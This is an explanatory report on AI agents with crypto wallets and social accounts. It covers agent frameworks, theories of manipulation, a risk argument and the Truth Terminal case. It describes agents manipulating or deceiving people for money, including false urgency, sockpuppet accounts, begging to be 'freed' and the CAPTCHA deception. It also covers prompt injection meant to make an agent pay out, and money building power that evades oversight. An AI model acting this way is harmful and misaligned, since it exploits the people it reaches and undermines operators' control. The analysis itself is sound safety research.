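# Persuasion risks from AI agents that hold wallets and post on social platforms

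## How an AI agent holds a wallet and runs a social account

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal someone gave it by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Since late 2024, some developers have built agents that post from public social media accounts and control cryptocurrency wallets. Such an agent can ask its followers for money, promote a token it holds, or pay people to do things. Its operator, the person or company that sets it up, writes its instructions and can usually change or stop it, but does not have to read each post or sign each payment.

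An AI agent with a wallet and a social account could influence many people, profit from it, and spend the profit on more influence, with little human supervision. How serious this risk is depends partly on how well AI systems persuade people and how reliably they can turn attention into money. It also depends on software details, such as who holds the wallet's key and whether a person reads each post before it goes out.

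### From text to actions

A language model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Given a prompt, it writes a continuation, and by itself it can do nothing else. elizaOS's *Components*, part of the documentation for a widely used agent program, starts from this limitation. An agent can do more because other software surrounds the model. That software lists the available tools in the prompt, the model writes the name of one, and the software runs the matching code. If the model names a posting tool and supplies some text, an ordinary program logs in to the account and publishes the text.

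ElizaOS is an open-source framework for building such agents. A crypto collective then named ai16z popularised it in October 2024, according to *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026), a study of agents that trade or give investment advice. Gao, Walters and colleagues, who developed ElizaOS, designed it for blockchains and social media from the outset (*Eliza*, 2025). An operator begins with a character file, which sets the agent's backstory, its posting style, the model it runs on and the services it can reach.

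Suppose someone on X asks an elizaOS agent about a token. Small programs called "providers" first add information to the model's prompt: the time, the recent conversation, stored facts, and perhaps a wallet balance and current prices. The model then picks an "action". It might reply, ignore the message, or, if the operator has installed that ability, swap one token for another. Afterwards, "evaluators" review the exchange and save what seems useful. In one elizaOS example, a user mentions living in New York, and the evaluator stores that as a fact. A provider can add that fact to the prompt the next time they talk, so an agent can accumulate personal details about the people it is trying to persuade.

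Each action pairs a check with the code that carries it out. elizaOS illustrates this with an action that sends tokens. The check passes if the incoming message contains "send" and "0x", the start of an Ethereum address. The code then reads an address and an amount from the message and makes the transfer. This teaching example is unsafe to deploy as it stands because it never checks who is asking for the transfer. Gao and colleagues call robust validation essential for actions with money at stake. Trading is not part of the core program. Yu and colleagues note that operators add it through optional plugins, so some agents built on ElizaOS cannot move funds.

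Posting runs on a timer. In the sample code of elizaOS's *Developer Guide*, the program gathers the agent's recent posts, trending topics and the character file, asks the model for a new post, publishes the result and sets the timer again. The standard gap is 90 to 180 minutes, which works out at 8 to 16 posts a day. For replies, the program fetches up to 100 posts from the account's timeline and ranks the new ones by a score:

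S = 3u + 2t + 5r

Here u rates the author, t the freshness of the post and r its relevance to the agent, each from 0 to 10. The author rating starts at 5 and rises by 2 for a verified account and by 1 for more than 10,000 followers, with smaller adjustments for other traits. Freshness is 10 minus half the post's age in hours, with a minimum of zero. A brand-new post of relevance 6 from a verified account with 20,000 followers scores 24 + 20 + 30 = 74. An equally relevant ten-hour-old post from an unknown author scores 15 + 10 + 30 = 55. With these settings the agent tends to reply to prominent accounts, where more people will see it. An operator can also name target accounts, which get the maximum author rating.

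elizaOS gives two different defaults for all this. Automated posting is off in the *Developer Guide* and on in elizaOS's *Twitter/X Connector*, a page for a related package that currently sits outside the project's plugin registry. The guide shows one agent running several accounts, while the connector allows only one. What a given agent does thus depends on the version its operator installed and the settings the operator chose.

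### Keys, transfers and tokens

A blockchain is a ledger of balances and transactions that many computers keep in matching copies. Each balance belongs to an address, a string of characters with no name attached, which is controlled with a secret number called a private key. A wallet is the software that holds these keys. To move funds, software uses the key to sign an instruction. The network accepts any valid signature, whether a person or a program produced it, so an agent can control cryptocurrency more directly than it could control a bank account, which a bank opens only for a customer it has identified.

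Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has recorded it. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, treat this as one of the main differences between crypto and conventional finance, where a bank can often undo a mistaken payment. Their example is an agent named Lobstar Wilde, which sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip.

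A token is a tradable unit recorded on a blockchain. A memecoin is a token whose price depends on attention rather than income or use. A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to hold its price at a fixed level, usually one US dollar. Agents mostly pay in USDC, a dollar stablecoin from the company Circle. Issuers can freeze stablecoins held at a particular address, so stablecoins are a partial exception to the rule that nobody can interfere with a balance.

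A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that moves funds automatically when its conditions are met. In most cases, not even its author can change it once it is on the blockchain. One common use is the liquidity pool, a shared reserve of two assets that traders buy from and sell to at a price set by a formula. A pool lets a new token trade within minutes of its creation, without an exchange having to list it.

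### Getting a wallet and paying for things

Wallet services for agents keep the private key on separate infrastructure and sign the transfers that the agent requests. An agent could in principle generate its own key, but Base, a blockchain network that the US exchange Coinbase developed, advises developers against this because the key would appear in the text of the agent's conversation. Logs or intermediary software could then expose the key, and anyone who found it could take everything in the wallet.

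Coinbase's AgentKit is one of the older toolkits for giving agents wallets. According to Coinbase's *Overview*, it lets an agent transfer and swap tokens and deploy smart contracts, and it works with several agent frameworks, including ElizaOS. In February 2026 the company added a ready-made product. In *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, Reppel and Nickerson (2026) promised that a developer could have an agent holding and spending money in under two minutes. According to Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI*, an agent using the current version logs in with a one-time code sent by email. It can then hold USDC, trade for other tokens and pay for services, under spending caps.

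Coinbase for Agents, which followed in June 2026, connects assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude to the user's own Coinbase account, so the assistant trades with the user's money and has no separate funds. On December 4, 2026, Coinbase described another tool, Wallet MCP, that lets agents check holdings, start transactions and send funds, according to EconoTimes' *Coinbase Details Wallet MCP for AI-Agent Blockchain Transactions*.

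Virtuals Protocol, which runs on Base, combines the wallet with a token launch. Its software splits an agent's work between a planner and specialised "workers", each of which can run a series of functions, including blockchain transactions. According to Yu and colleagues, every agent receives a unique blockchain record that serves as both its identity and its wallet address. Each agent also gets its own token, which people can speculate on, whereas a developer using AgentKit can build an agent with nothing to sell to the public. Buyers first pay for the token in Virtuals' own currency, at a price set by a formula. Once the token's total value passes a threshold, it moves to a public liquidity pool. More than 17,000 agents had launched this way by September 2025.

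Two standards cover payments for services. x402, named after the web's status code for "payment required", lets a website charge an agent in stablecoins. According to iProUP's *Qué es AiFi, la infraestructura que lanzó Coinbase*, the agent finds a paid resource, sends the payment and carries on with its task without opening an account, entering a card number or subscribing. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is an open standard from a consortium of payment companies for purchases that agents make. Marino and Juels note that its payment methods include stablecoins and other cryptocurrencies.

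x402 has plenty of traffic and very little money. Coinbase counted more than 50 million transactions by February 2026, and its later figure, which iProUP reports, was above 205 million on Base alone, with USDC accounting for 99% of them. But in September 2026 채 (2026), in *코인베이스, AI 에이전트 결제 1억7600만 건인데 거래액은 7300만 달러 그쳐*, put the value of 176 million agent payments at just $73 million. That is about 41 cents each, the price of a data lookup or a little computing time. So these totals are evidence that software buys small services from other software, and they reveal almost nothing about agents paying people. An agent that wants a person's help does not need x402 in any case. It can send tokens straight to that person's address.

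### How much a person is involved

In the strictest setups, a person approves every transfer. Base offers AI assistants a connection that works this way. When the agent prepares a payment or swap, it receives a link, and no funds move until the user opens the link and approves. An operator can handle posts the same way by having the model write drafts and publishing the good ones by hand.

With money, the person more often sets limits and lets the agent act freely within them. Circle sells agent wallets with spending policies that the owner defines. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reported that Coinbase added to its own controls on November 11, 2026. Users can now cap each trade and each day's total, and can have the agent stop trading if their portfolio loses more than a chosen percentage. Limits on amounts don't restrict what a payment is for,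 so an agent that can pay $20 for weather data can also pay $20 to a person who will repost a false claim.

An operator can also let the agent run without human review. Once someone turns on automated posting in the *Developer Guide*'s sample code, the model's text is published without a person approving it. Another elizaOS outline of the posting loop includes a check against content policies before publication, but that check is part of the automatic cycle.

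Agents post and pay through separate software, so an operator can supervise the two differently. One operator might let the model post without review but personally sign every transfer, while another might select the posts and let the program trade on its own. People call both agents "autonomous", so the word alone doesn't show which actions a person controls.

Outsiders can rarely check whether an AI agent or a person decided to make a transfer. A blockchain shows that an address sent funds and when, but the signature is identical in both cases. The list of plugins an agent runs is also normally private. Yu and colleagues examined ten prominent projects and found four with public addresses whose transactions anyone could trace, but even for those four they could not establish whether the trades were automatic or needed a human signature. Only three of the ten actively traded pooled funds;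 five gave investment advice or ran simulations, and two used passive strategies. The Virtuals team told them that most agents on its platform were basic connections to outside services and that few were capable of advanced execution. The sample was small and hand-picked, so these proportions may not hold for agents generally, but the problem with signatures is general because it comes from how blockchains work.

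Social accounts have the same problem. Anyone with the account's credentials can post, and readers see only the finished text. Operators have reasons to misstate how much the agent does on its own. A token sells better with a story about an independent machine behind it, and an operator facing complaints may prefer to blame the machine.

One partial remedy is to run the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can produce cryptographic proof of which code is running. EigenCloud, a computing company, released a toolkit for this in 2026, also named AgentKit. MPost's *EigenCloud Introduces AgentKit To Power Verifiable, Revenue-Generating AI Agents With Onchain Capabilities* describes the toolkit's demonstration agent, Sovra, as a cartoonist program that auctions its drawings, pays for its own computing and controls the credentials of its social accounts.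 Such proof can establish that a particular program made a transfer, but not that the program's author had no particular outcome in mind. Agents that run outside such an environment offer no comparable proof.

### The loop between posts and money

Automated social accounts and trading bots both existed long before language models could run them. An ordinary automated account can gather followers but has no money to spend on gathering more, while a trading bot has no audience. An agent with both money and an audience can use each to increase the other. Its posts draw attention, some of the people who see them buy its token or send it funds, and the funds pay for more computing, paid promotion, or human helpers. Truth Terminal, the best-known case, publicly promoted a memecoin that it held in its own wallet.

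Developers sell this combination as a feature. Marino and Juels cite an ElizaOS "Token Launcher" agent that creates memecoins, manages their liquidity, runs viral campaigns and builds communities around them. They also argue that the loop could arise without anyone designing it. Money is useful for almost any goal, so an agent told only to maximise something like audience size might raise capital and hire people as a shortcut. This prediction is theoretical and assumes the agent has working payment tools and loose instructions.

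The loop also depends on willing people at nearly every point. Someone has to read the posts, someone has to buy the token, and a helper has to accept the payment. An operator who can access the agent's keys can take the money out at any time.

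## Persuasion, manipulation, mobilisation and paid promotion

An AI agent can try to get a follower to buy its token by explaining what the token does, inventing a deadline, rallying fans who already own some, or paying a stranger to praise it. These methods range from ordinary salesmanship to something close to fraud, so a warning about persuasive agents is of little use unless it specifies which kinds of influence it covers.

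### Rational persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any attempt to change what a person believes or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's mind or behaviour by supplying relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting mental biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that probably damages the person's ability to decide well for themselves. An agent promoting a token persuades rationally when it lays out the token's supply, its uses and the operator's share, and manipulates when it announces a fake one-hour deadline, which discourages followers from checking anything.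 Many real messages do both. The paper's example is a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise while shaming the client about their body.

Deception is the kind of manipulation that gives someone a false belief, and it can be done with true statements. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. A person can also manipulate you without deception, for example by playing on your guilt.

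Coercion leaves the victim with only one acceptable option. An agent that threatened to publish someone's private messages unless they paid would be coercing them. The victim's reasoning may be sound, and paying may be the sensible choice.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes two of the same researchers, restates this scheme for testing models. The team looked for eight cues in a model's text: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an outside group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Frequent use of these cues did not reliably make the tested model more successful.

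### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation does to a person's decision-making, from outcome harm, which follows from the decision. Manipulation always involves process harm, even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues explain that it also causes outcome harm only if it changes what the person thinks or does in a way that is bad for them. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still cause outcome harm, for instance when sound advice about diet leads someone into an eating disorder.

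With tokens, process harm and outcome harm can occur separately. If an agent lies to a follower, who buys a token and then sells it at double the price, the follower has suffered process harm but made money. Another follower who reads an accurate description of the token, buys it and loses everything has suffered only outcome harm. Whether a buyer gains or loses depends largely on when they sell, which nobody knows when the post goes out. An observer can judge the process from the post and the facts behind it, without waiting to see how the price moves. This is a practical reason to prefer a process test, although the EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

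### What philosophers disagree about

The DeepMind definitions draw on philosophers who disagree with one another. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) hold that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. On their view, a person who notices an influence can weigh it like any other consideration, and the decision remains their own. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) applies this idea to AI, defining AI manipulation as covertly steering users towards an objective hidden from them. It studies an interface that alerts chatbot users to manipulation.

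In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle points out that much manipulation is open, which is a difficulty for the view that manipulation is hidden influence. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what the other person wants. Defenders of the hidden-influence view can reply that someone who gives in to an open guilt trip has merely acted on a bad reason. Noggle's own theory is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure gets people to act against their own better judgement. But some people who yield to pressure may not be acting against their better judgement.

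The dispute matters for agents because much of what they do is public. In practice, DeepMind's list of cues is closer to Noggle's view, since it includes appeals to guilt and pressure to conform, both of which can be completely open.

Philosophers also disagree about how wrong manipulation is. Akbulut and colleagues treat it as always harmful to some degree, though other considerations could outweigh the harm. Noggle finds it plausible that some manipulation isn't wrong at all, such as a feint in sport or a play that works on the audience's emotions. Many agents are partly entertainment, so this exception could cover some of what they post.

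### Mobilisation, payment and promotion

Mobilisation means getting people to act, often people who already agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that AI conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support a cause, and changed actions mainly among people who already did. If the same holds for tokens, an agent could make money without persuading any sceptics. Mobilisation is defined by its effect, not its method, so it includes both an honest reminder with a link and a manipulative one with a fake deadline.

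Paying someone to act gives them a new option without interfering with their reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues count a promised reward as deceptive only if the agent never delivers it. Payment can still be exploitative, which they define as taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Offering a desperate worker a few cents for an hour's work might qualify.

A speaker who owns an asset can promote it by recommending it or just drawing attention to it, and benefits if its price rises. Customers accept similar promotion from shopkeepers because they expect a shopkeeper to want a sale, but followers of a funny account may not expect it to have a financial interest. Unlike the price of a shop's goods, a memecoin's price depends on attention, so the speaker can profit by selling to the people the posts attracted, even if those people later lose money.

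In paid promotion, an agent pays someone else to praise a token. The agent can tell that person everything about the arrangement and still deceive readers who mistake the praise for a sincere opinion.

### Four hard cases

An agent might joke about a token it holds without saying anything false. The jokes give no evidence that the token is worth buying, so they aren't rational persuasion, but they aren't obviously manipulation either. Noggle gives other examples of influence that falls between the two, such as dressing up for a job interview.

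The most likely fault is concealment, because readers may take the jokes for a fan's enthusiasm when they are a holder's advertising. People could disagree about whether the holding is concealed if the agent's wallet address is public, since any follower can look it up. Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden only if the person is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it, so a well-publicised address may be enough to make the influence not hidden. Carroll and colleagues define covertness by how unaware the person actually is, so the influence remains covert for a follower who never looks. Buyers also differ, since someone who spends $5 to take part in a joke may have got what they wanted even if the price falls to zero, unlike someone who put in their savings. Stating the holding plainly next to the jokes would answer most of the objection, but it would not protect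 the second buyer from a loss.

**Begging for freedom.** An agent that openly begs for money to "free itself" hides neither its request nor its purpose. On the hidden-influence view, it may not be manipulative, provided what it says is true. But the appeal may work through guilt, and El-Sayed and colleagues class explicit claims to sentience as misrepresentation of identity. They assume that AI systems cannot have mental states. Someone who thinks an AI system might be conscious would not call the claim plainly false.

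If the operator holds the wallet's keys, an agent's appeal for donations to gain independence is deceptive whether or not the agent has feelings, because the money gives it no independence. The same post reaches people who take the plea literally, and the agent collects from them too, which weakens the best defence of the appeal, that everyone understands it as a performance. That defence may hold for followers who donate for fun.

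An agent that pays strangers to photograph shop windows or deliver flowers causes no process harm, and probably no outcome harm, if it describes the job truthfully and pays what it promised.

People disagree about how much a worker hired by an AI agent is entitled to know. Several harmless errands could add up to a project that each worker would have refused to join. But a courier for an ordinary company doesn't know the purpose of every parcel either, so critics have to explain why an AI client should disclose more. One possible reason is that a company has an address and legal duties, whereas an anonymous agent may leave the worker with nobody to complain to. Lying about who is asking is more clearly wrong. El-Sayed and colleagues cite an incident in which a language model pretended to be a visually impaired human to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs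 out. The task was trivial, but the person agreed to it under a false belief, and completing it defeated a safeguard.

Suppose one operator runs a hundred accounts that pretend to be independent, and each says something true about a token. Readers would be misled about how many people hold the opinion, even though every statement about the token would pass a fact-check.

One operator can mislead a reader by recommending a token from many accounts that appear independent. Suppose the reader thinks the token is equally likely to be sound or worthless, and treats each independent recommendation as raising the odds that it is sound by 10%. After 20 recommendations the odds are 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, which is a probability of 87%. If all 20 come from one operator and carry no more information than a single recommendation, the odds should be 1.1 to 1, a probability of 52%. The reader's reasoning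 is correct, but the operator has led them to assume wrongly that the recommendations are independent. Two of the mechanisms that El-Sayed and colleagues describe can add to the effect. Readers may feel pressure to conform, and the operator can cherry-pick which truths the accounts repeat.

This is the clearest deception of the four, though some people defend it. People have long written under several names, and a reader who checks every claim loses little. An operator might also use the accounts to spread a true and urgent warning, in which case the good result could outweigh the deceit. The main difficulty is detection, because each post looks innocent on its own. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation, which examines conversations between one model and one person, only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

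### Can a program manipulate without intending to?

An operator might tell an agent to raise more donations without saying how. If the agent tries many appeals and keeps whichever brings in the most money, it may settle on guilt and false urgency even though nobody chose those tactics.

One answer is that the program has manipulated the donors. The 2024 definition from El-Sayed and colleagues supports this, because it depends only on a text's likely effect on its reader. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *Rethinking Manipulation* that much online influence is non-accidental even though nobody intends it, because its function is to affect people. The appeals in the example stayed in use because they worked on donors, so their effect is also non-accidental.

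The opposite answer is that only something with a mind can manipulate, which excludes programs that lack one. Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition of manipulation. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a view that talk of manipulative algorithms is loose speech about the people who design them. This view keeps attention on someone who can be held responsible, but it is hard to apply to the donation example, where the operator may not have known which appeals the agent would find.

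Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't require consciousness, so a program could satisfy it. Requiring intent in this sense excludes flukes, such as a manipulative message that a system produces once while trying things at random, but researchers have no agreed way to measure intent. For example, Akbulut and colleagues' 2026 definition has manipulation "deliberately" circumventing a person's reasoning, but their test counts cues in the text, which cannot show whether anything was deliberate.

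The process harm to the donor is the same whether or not the agent intends to manipulate. Intent matters more for blame, but the operator cannot avoid blame by attributing the manipulation to the program. Carroll and colleagues maintain that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, and Noggle describes a view on which an algorithm is manipulative because its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation.

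### The risk argument

The worry about agents with wallets and social accounts can now be stated as six premises:

1. Text written by AI can get people to act and pay.
2. Automated accounts can reach enough people for this to matter.
3. Agents or their operators can turn attention into money.
4. That money adds to an agent's power and makes the agent harder to stop.
5. Agents will deceive people when someone tells them to or when deception brings a reward.
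6. Present safeguards do not prevent this.

If all six are true, such agents can manipulate people for money and use that money to reach more people, without anyone reliably stopping them.

The premises come in degrees, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Money spent in response to an agent's posts is roughly

M = N × p × m

where N is the number of people the posts reach, p the share of them who pay, and m the average payment. If posts reach a million people and one in a thousand spends $20, the total is $20,000. An agent can thus be a poor persuader and still bring in a good deal, provided its audience is large. How much of that the agent or its operator can keep is a separate matter, because someone who buys a token may be paying another trader.

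An agent could raise all of this income by honestly mobilising its fans. Without the fifth premise, the argument is about effective fundraisers and promoters whose buyers may still lose money. Without the fourth, it is about fraud that software makes cheaper to commit, which is serious, but the person to stop is still the operator. A safeguard doesn't have to defeat every premise. For example, a strict limit on what an agent can spend would leave its posts as persuasive as before but weaken the link between money and power.

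## How Truth Terminal gathered followers and money

Truth Terminal began as a hobby. Burt Helm's *It's AI! It's Crypto—It's Crypto Meets AI!* describes its maker, Andy Ayrey, as an artist and web designer in rural New Zealand. Within a year of its first post, people were calling Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

### Two chatbots and a joke religion

In March 2024 Ayrey set two copies of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic language model, to converse without end, and published the results on a website called Infinite Backrooms. According to Blake Dodge's 2025 profile of Ayrey in Pirate Wires, he had primed one copy with talk of self-awareness and consciousness, and had prompted the other to simulate a computer, which took it out of its usual role as a polite assistant. About a third of their 9,000 conversations drifted towards ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. In one, the two copies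 produced a religion about "goatse", an obscene shock image from the early web.

Ayrey thought the joke was catchy enough to spread. According to the chronology in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*, on April 20, 2024, he released a mock-academic paper, written with Claude, about religions that language models invent. The paper's main example was this "Goatse Gospel".

*Truth Terminal*, a reconstruction of events posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2024, reports that Ayrey then took a version of Llama, Meta's freely available language model, and trained it further on the paper and about 500 of the strangest Backrooms conversations. In Dodge's somewhat different account, Ayrey wanted a model of himself that could talk to Claude in his place, but a coding error filled most of the training data with moments when Claude had refused his requests. The resulting model was a crude, attention-seeking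 teenage version of Ayrey.

On either account, the bot's later preaching repeated what Ayrey had trained it on. It posted for three weeks without mentioning goatse, began on July 8 in reply to a user who had written about "deep shitposts", and hardly stopped afterwards. A model trained on so many goatse jokes was likely to make one sooner or later. The *Truth Terminal* reconstruction offers a more alarming comparison, to a sleeper agent, which is a model with a hidden behaviour that a trigger releases. But researchers who build sleeper agents train the trigger in on purpose, and nobody did so here.

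### The request for funds

The account began posting on X on June 17, 2024. The model posted by typing commands into a simulated computer terminal. The terminal displayed a reminder, in capital letters, to keep returning to Twitter, so the model kept posting partly because it was told to.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, was among Truth Terminal's first few dozen followers. After Ayrey shared an image of what the bot said it would do with $5 million, Andreessen posted a call on July 8 to "free" it. In the public negotiation that followed, the bot asked for $10,000 to $15,000 to adjust its model and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security "in case I get locked up", as Squiffs reported in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*. It also proposed a film and a token that only people who had engaged with it could buy. On July 9 Andreessen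 sent about $50,000 in bitcoin as a one-time grant.

The bot needed human help even to receive the gift. According to MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet*, it answered Andreessen's request for a wallet address by making one up. Ayrey then created a real wallet and corrected the post. MDZ adds that the money would otherwise have been lost, but this is doubtful, because bitcoin addresses contain a built-in check and wallet software would probably have rejected an invented one.

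This is close to the hard case of an agent that begs for its freedom while its operator holds the keys. It is less clear whether anyone was fooled. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* argues that Andreessen knew he was giving money to Ayrey and that both men played up the story for fun. If so, the grant is poor evidence that an AI can persuade a wary person to give away $50,000, and better evidence that a rich admirer will pay for entertainment. People watching the exchange may have taken it more literally. Months later, Ben Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) still presented the bot as autonomous in *Truth Terminal*, an episode of their podcast.

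It is hard to say how much of the audience Andreessen brought. Dodge reports 8,000 followers in the first week, but dates the launch to July and puts the negotiation in that same week. The *Truth Terminal* reconstruction cites a post from June 17, which makes the earlier launch more likely but leaves it unclear which week Dodge's figure covers. The following later grew to 113,000 by the time Blockworks wrote about GOAT in October, and to about 250,000 in 2025.

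### The launch of GOAT

For three months the bot made little more money. Its talk of a token had attracted people who replied to its posts hoping to qualify to buy one, but Squiffs notes that their interest faded.

On the evening of October 10, 2024, the bot posted about an imaginary species, "Goatseus Maximus". The *Truth Terminal* reconstruction gives the times of what followed, without a time zone:

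- 10:11 pm: the bot posts about the species.
- 11:17 pm: an X user links the bot to a newly created memecoin of that name, with the ticker GOAT.
- 1:16 am: Ayrey asks the bot whether it endorses the coin.
- 1:28 am: the bot says that it does.

An unidentified person had created GOAT on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can launch a token on the Solana blockchain. According to Squiffs, traders who had already bought some coaxed the bot into discussing it. The bot endorsed GOAT as "a funny meme that has people excited", which promoted the token without making a rational case for it.

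The coin's market capitalisation (its latest price multiplied by the number of coins in existence) then rose for weeks. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain data company Arkham, reported that it passed $300 million within six days. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent* (2024), by the philosopher Seth Lazar, recorded a peak of almost $900 million by October 25. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* gives a similar figure for about the same time.

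| Date | GOAT's market capitalisation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 10, 2024, at launch | $4,000 | Squiffs |
| Soon after the endorsement | $19 million | Squiffs |
| October 14 | over $150 million | Protos |
| October 15 | $225 million | Protos |
| Six days after launch | over $300 million | Arkham |
| Less than two weeks after launch | over $800 million | Blockworks |
| By October 25 | almost $900 million at its peak | Lazar |
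| Mid-November | over $1 billion | *Truth Terminal* |
| Peak, date not given | $1.3 billion | Pirate Wires |

After an X user asked Truth Terminal for a Solana address, people sent about 1.93 million GOAT to the wallet it named. This was only about 0.2% of the total supply of roughly a billion, but it was worth about $1 million on paper once GOAT reached $0.52, which Lazar dates to October 20. Ayrey held another 1.25 million GOAT, which he said other people had given him.

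Strangers kept sending tokens to Truth Terminal's wallet, and within two weeks it held more than 300 kinds, most of them worthless. Blockworks compares the wallet to a billboard because anyone could look up its holdings, which made sending it a new coin a cheap way to advertise the coin. Fans also searched the old Backrooms conversations and found a rough plan for a coin called SCOOP that gave half the supply to one holder. Somebody created the coin and sent that half to Truth Terminal. The gift was briefly worth more than $7 million, several times the value of the bot's GOAT holdings.

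The attention soon swamped the account. Ayrey complained that every continuation the model offered him was now "coin shilling". At one point the bot posted about a token after somebody threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce its dealings with crypto promoters.

### Who chose the posts and who held the keys

A simpler story spread in October. The Daily Dot traced it to a viral post by an X account named AISafetyMemes, which claimed that Andreessen had sent an AI agent $50,000 to help it escape and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Neither Ayrey nor the bot created GOAT, and Andreessen denied owning any or having any connection with it. In July, the day after the grant, Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* had already tied the money to a goatse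 memecoin, three months before one existed. The mistake was understandable, because the bot had pitched a token to Andreessen.

The popular story also exaggerates the bot's independence. Ayrey said it ran semi-autonomously and often relied on human discretion. In an interview with Zarinah Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he explained that the model produces alternative continuations, or "branches", and that he selects among them, looking for something new. Lazar reports that he also filtered out racism and chose which posts the bot answered. Blockworks says he approved the bot's posts, and guesses that he nudged it towards Andreessen, since hundreds of other people were seeking its attention at the time.

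Ayrey has also insisted that the bot wrote all its own posts, in a statement quoted in ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Both claims can be true. Suppose 5% of the model's continuations would endorse a particular coin. An operator who reads 20 continuations has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one endorsement, compared with 5% for an operator who reads only one, and can publish it without writing any of the text. Nobody outside the project knows how many continuations Ayrey usually read, or whether he read several before the endorsement of GOAT. But he did put the question to the bot himself, so the endorsement was not spontaneous.

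Ayrey also told Agnew that the bot had persuaded him, through its humour, to act on its behalf. This is one man's impression of a program he built and enjoyed, but it describes a way for a model to affect the world without direct access to money.

The evidence about the money is more consistent. In October 2024 Ayrey said that he managed the bot's wallet and would leave its holdings alone until he set up a legal entity with transparent rules. The bot could not sign transactions during the boom. Many people tried prompt injection, writing messages designed to make the model send them funds, but Lazar points out that this was futile because any transfer had to go through Ayrey. The case is evidence that an AI account can attract money, but it provides almost no evidence about what an agent would do with money it could spend freely.

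Having a human custodian did not guarantee safety either. Pirate Wires reports that a hacker in Australia broke into Ayrey's accounts, used them to cheat token buyers, and gambled away the proceeds in online casinos.

### The foundation and the sale

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation for the bot. Dodge reports that it lets Truth Terminal enter into contracts with the help of human custodians. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* says the foundation is also meant to protect the bot from outside interference and give it legal and technical support. Ayrey sees the foundation as a temporary arrangement until the bot can become an autonomous entity. But a foundation legally acts through the people who run it, so control moved from one person to a small group, and the software gained none.

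By then the wallet's most valuable asset was Fartcoin, another memecoin inspired by the bot's posts. Its market capitalisation reached $2.4 billion that month. Fartcoin's promoters had donated tokens to the bot, hoping that the publicity would raise the price. Ayrey and the bot's financial committee worried that selling on the open market would crash the price, so they accepted a private offer from an anonymous buyer, who agreed not to resell in a way that moved it. They completed the sale on January 21. CryptoRank counts 15 million Fartcoin sold, and Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, values the deal at $25 million, or about $1.67 a coin. Despite these precautions, Fartcoin fell 13% in a day when the news came out.

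The project spent some of the proceeds on more GOAT, another memecoin. The sale is the clearest example of the loop between posts and money in the bot's history. The bot's jokes inspired a coin, the coin's promoters gave the project some for publicity, and the project sold it. People made each of the financial decisions. Some of the money may also have paid for development, but no published account describes the bot using it to buy followers or hire promoters.

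Ayrey had meanwhile turned his attention to Upward Spiral, his research lab, which tries to give AI models "pro-social" values through their training data. In 2025 Truth Terminal was talking there with people who study AI consciousness and child development. It repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money, and he still withheld some of its posts.

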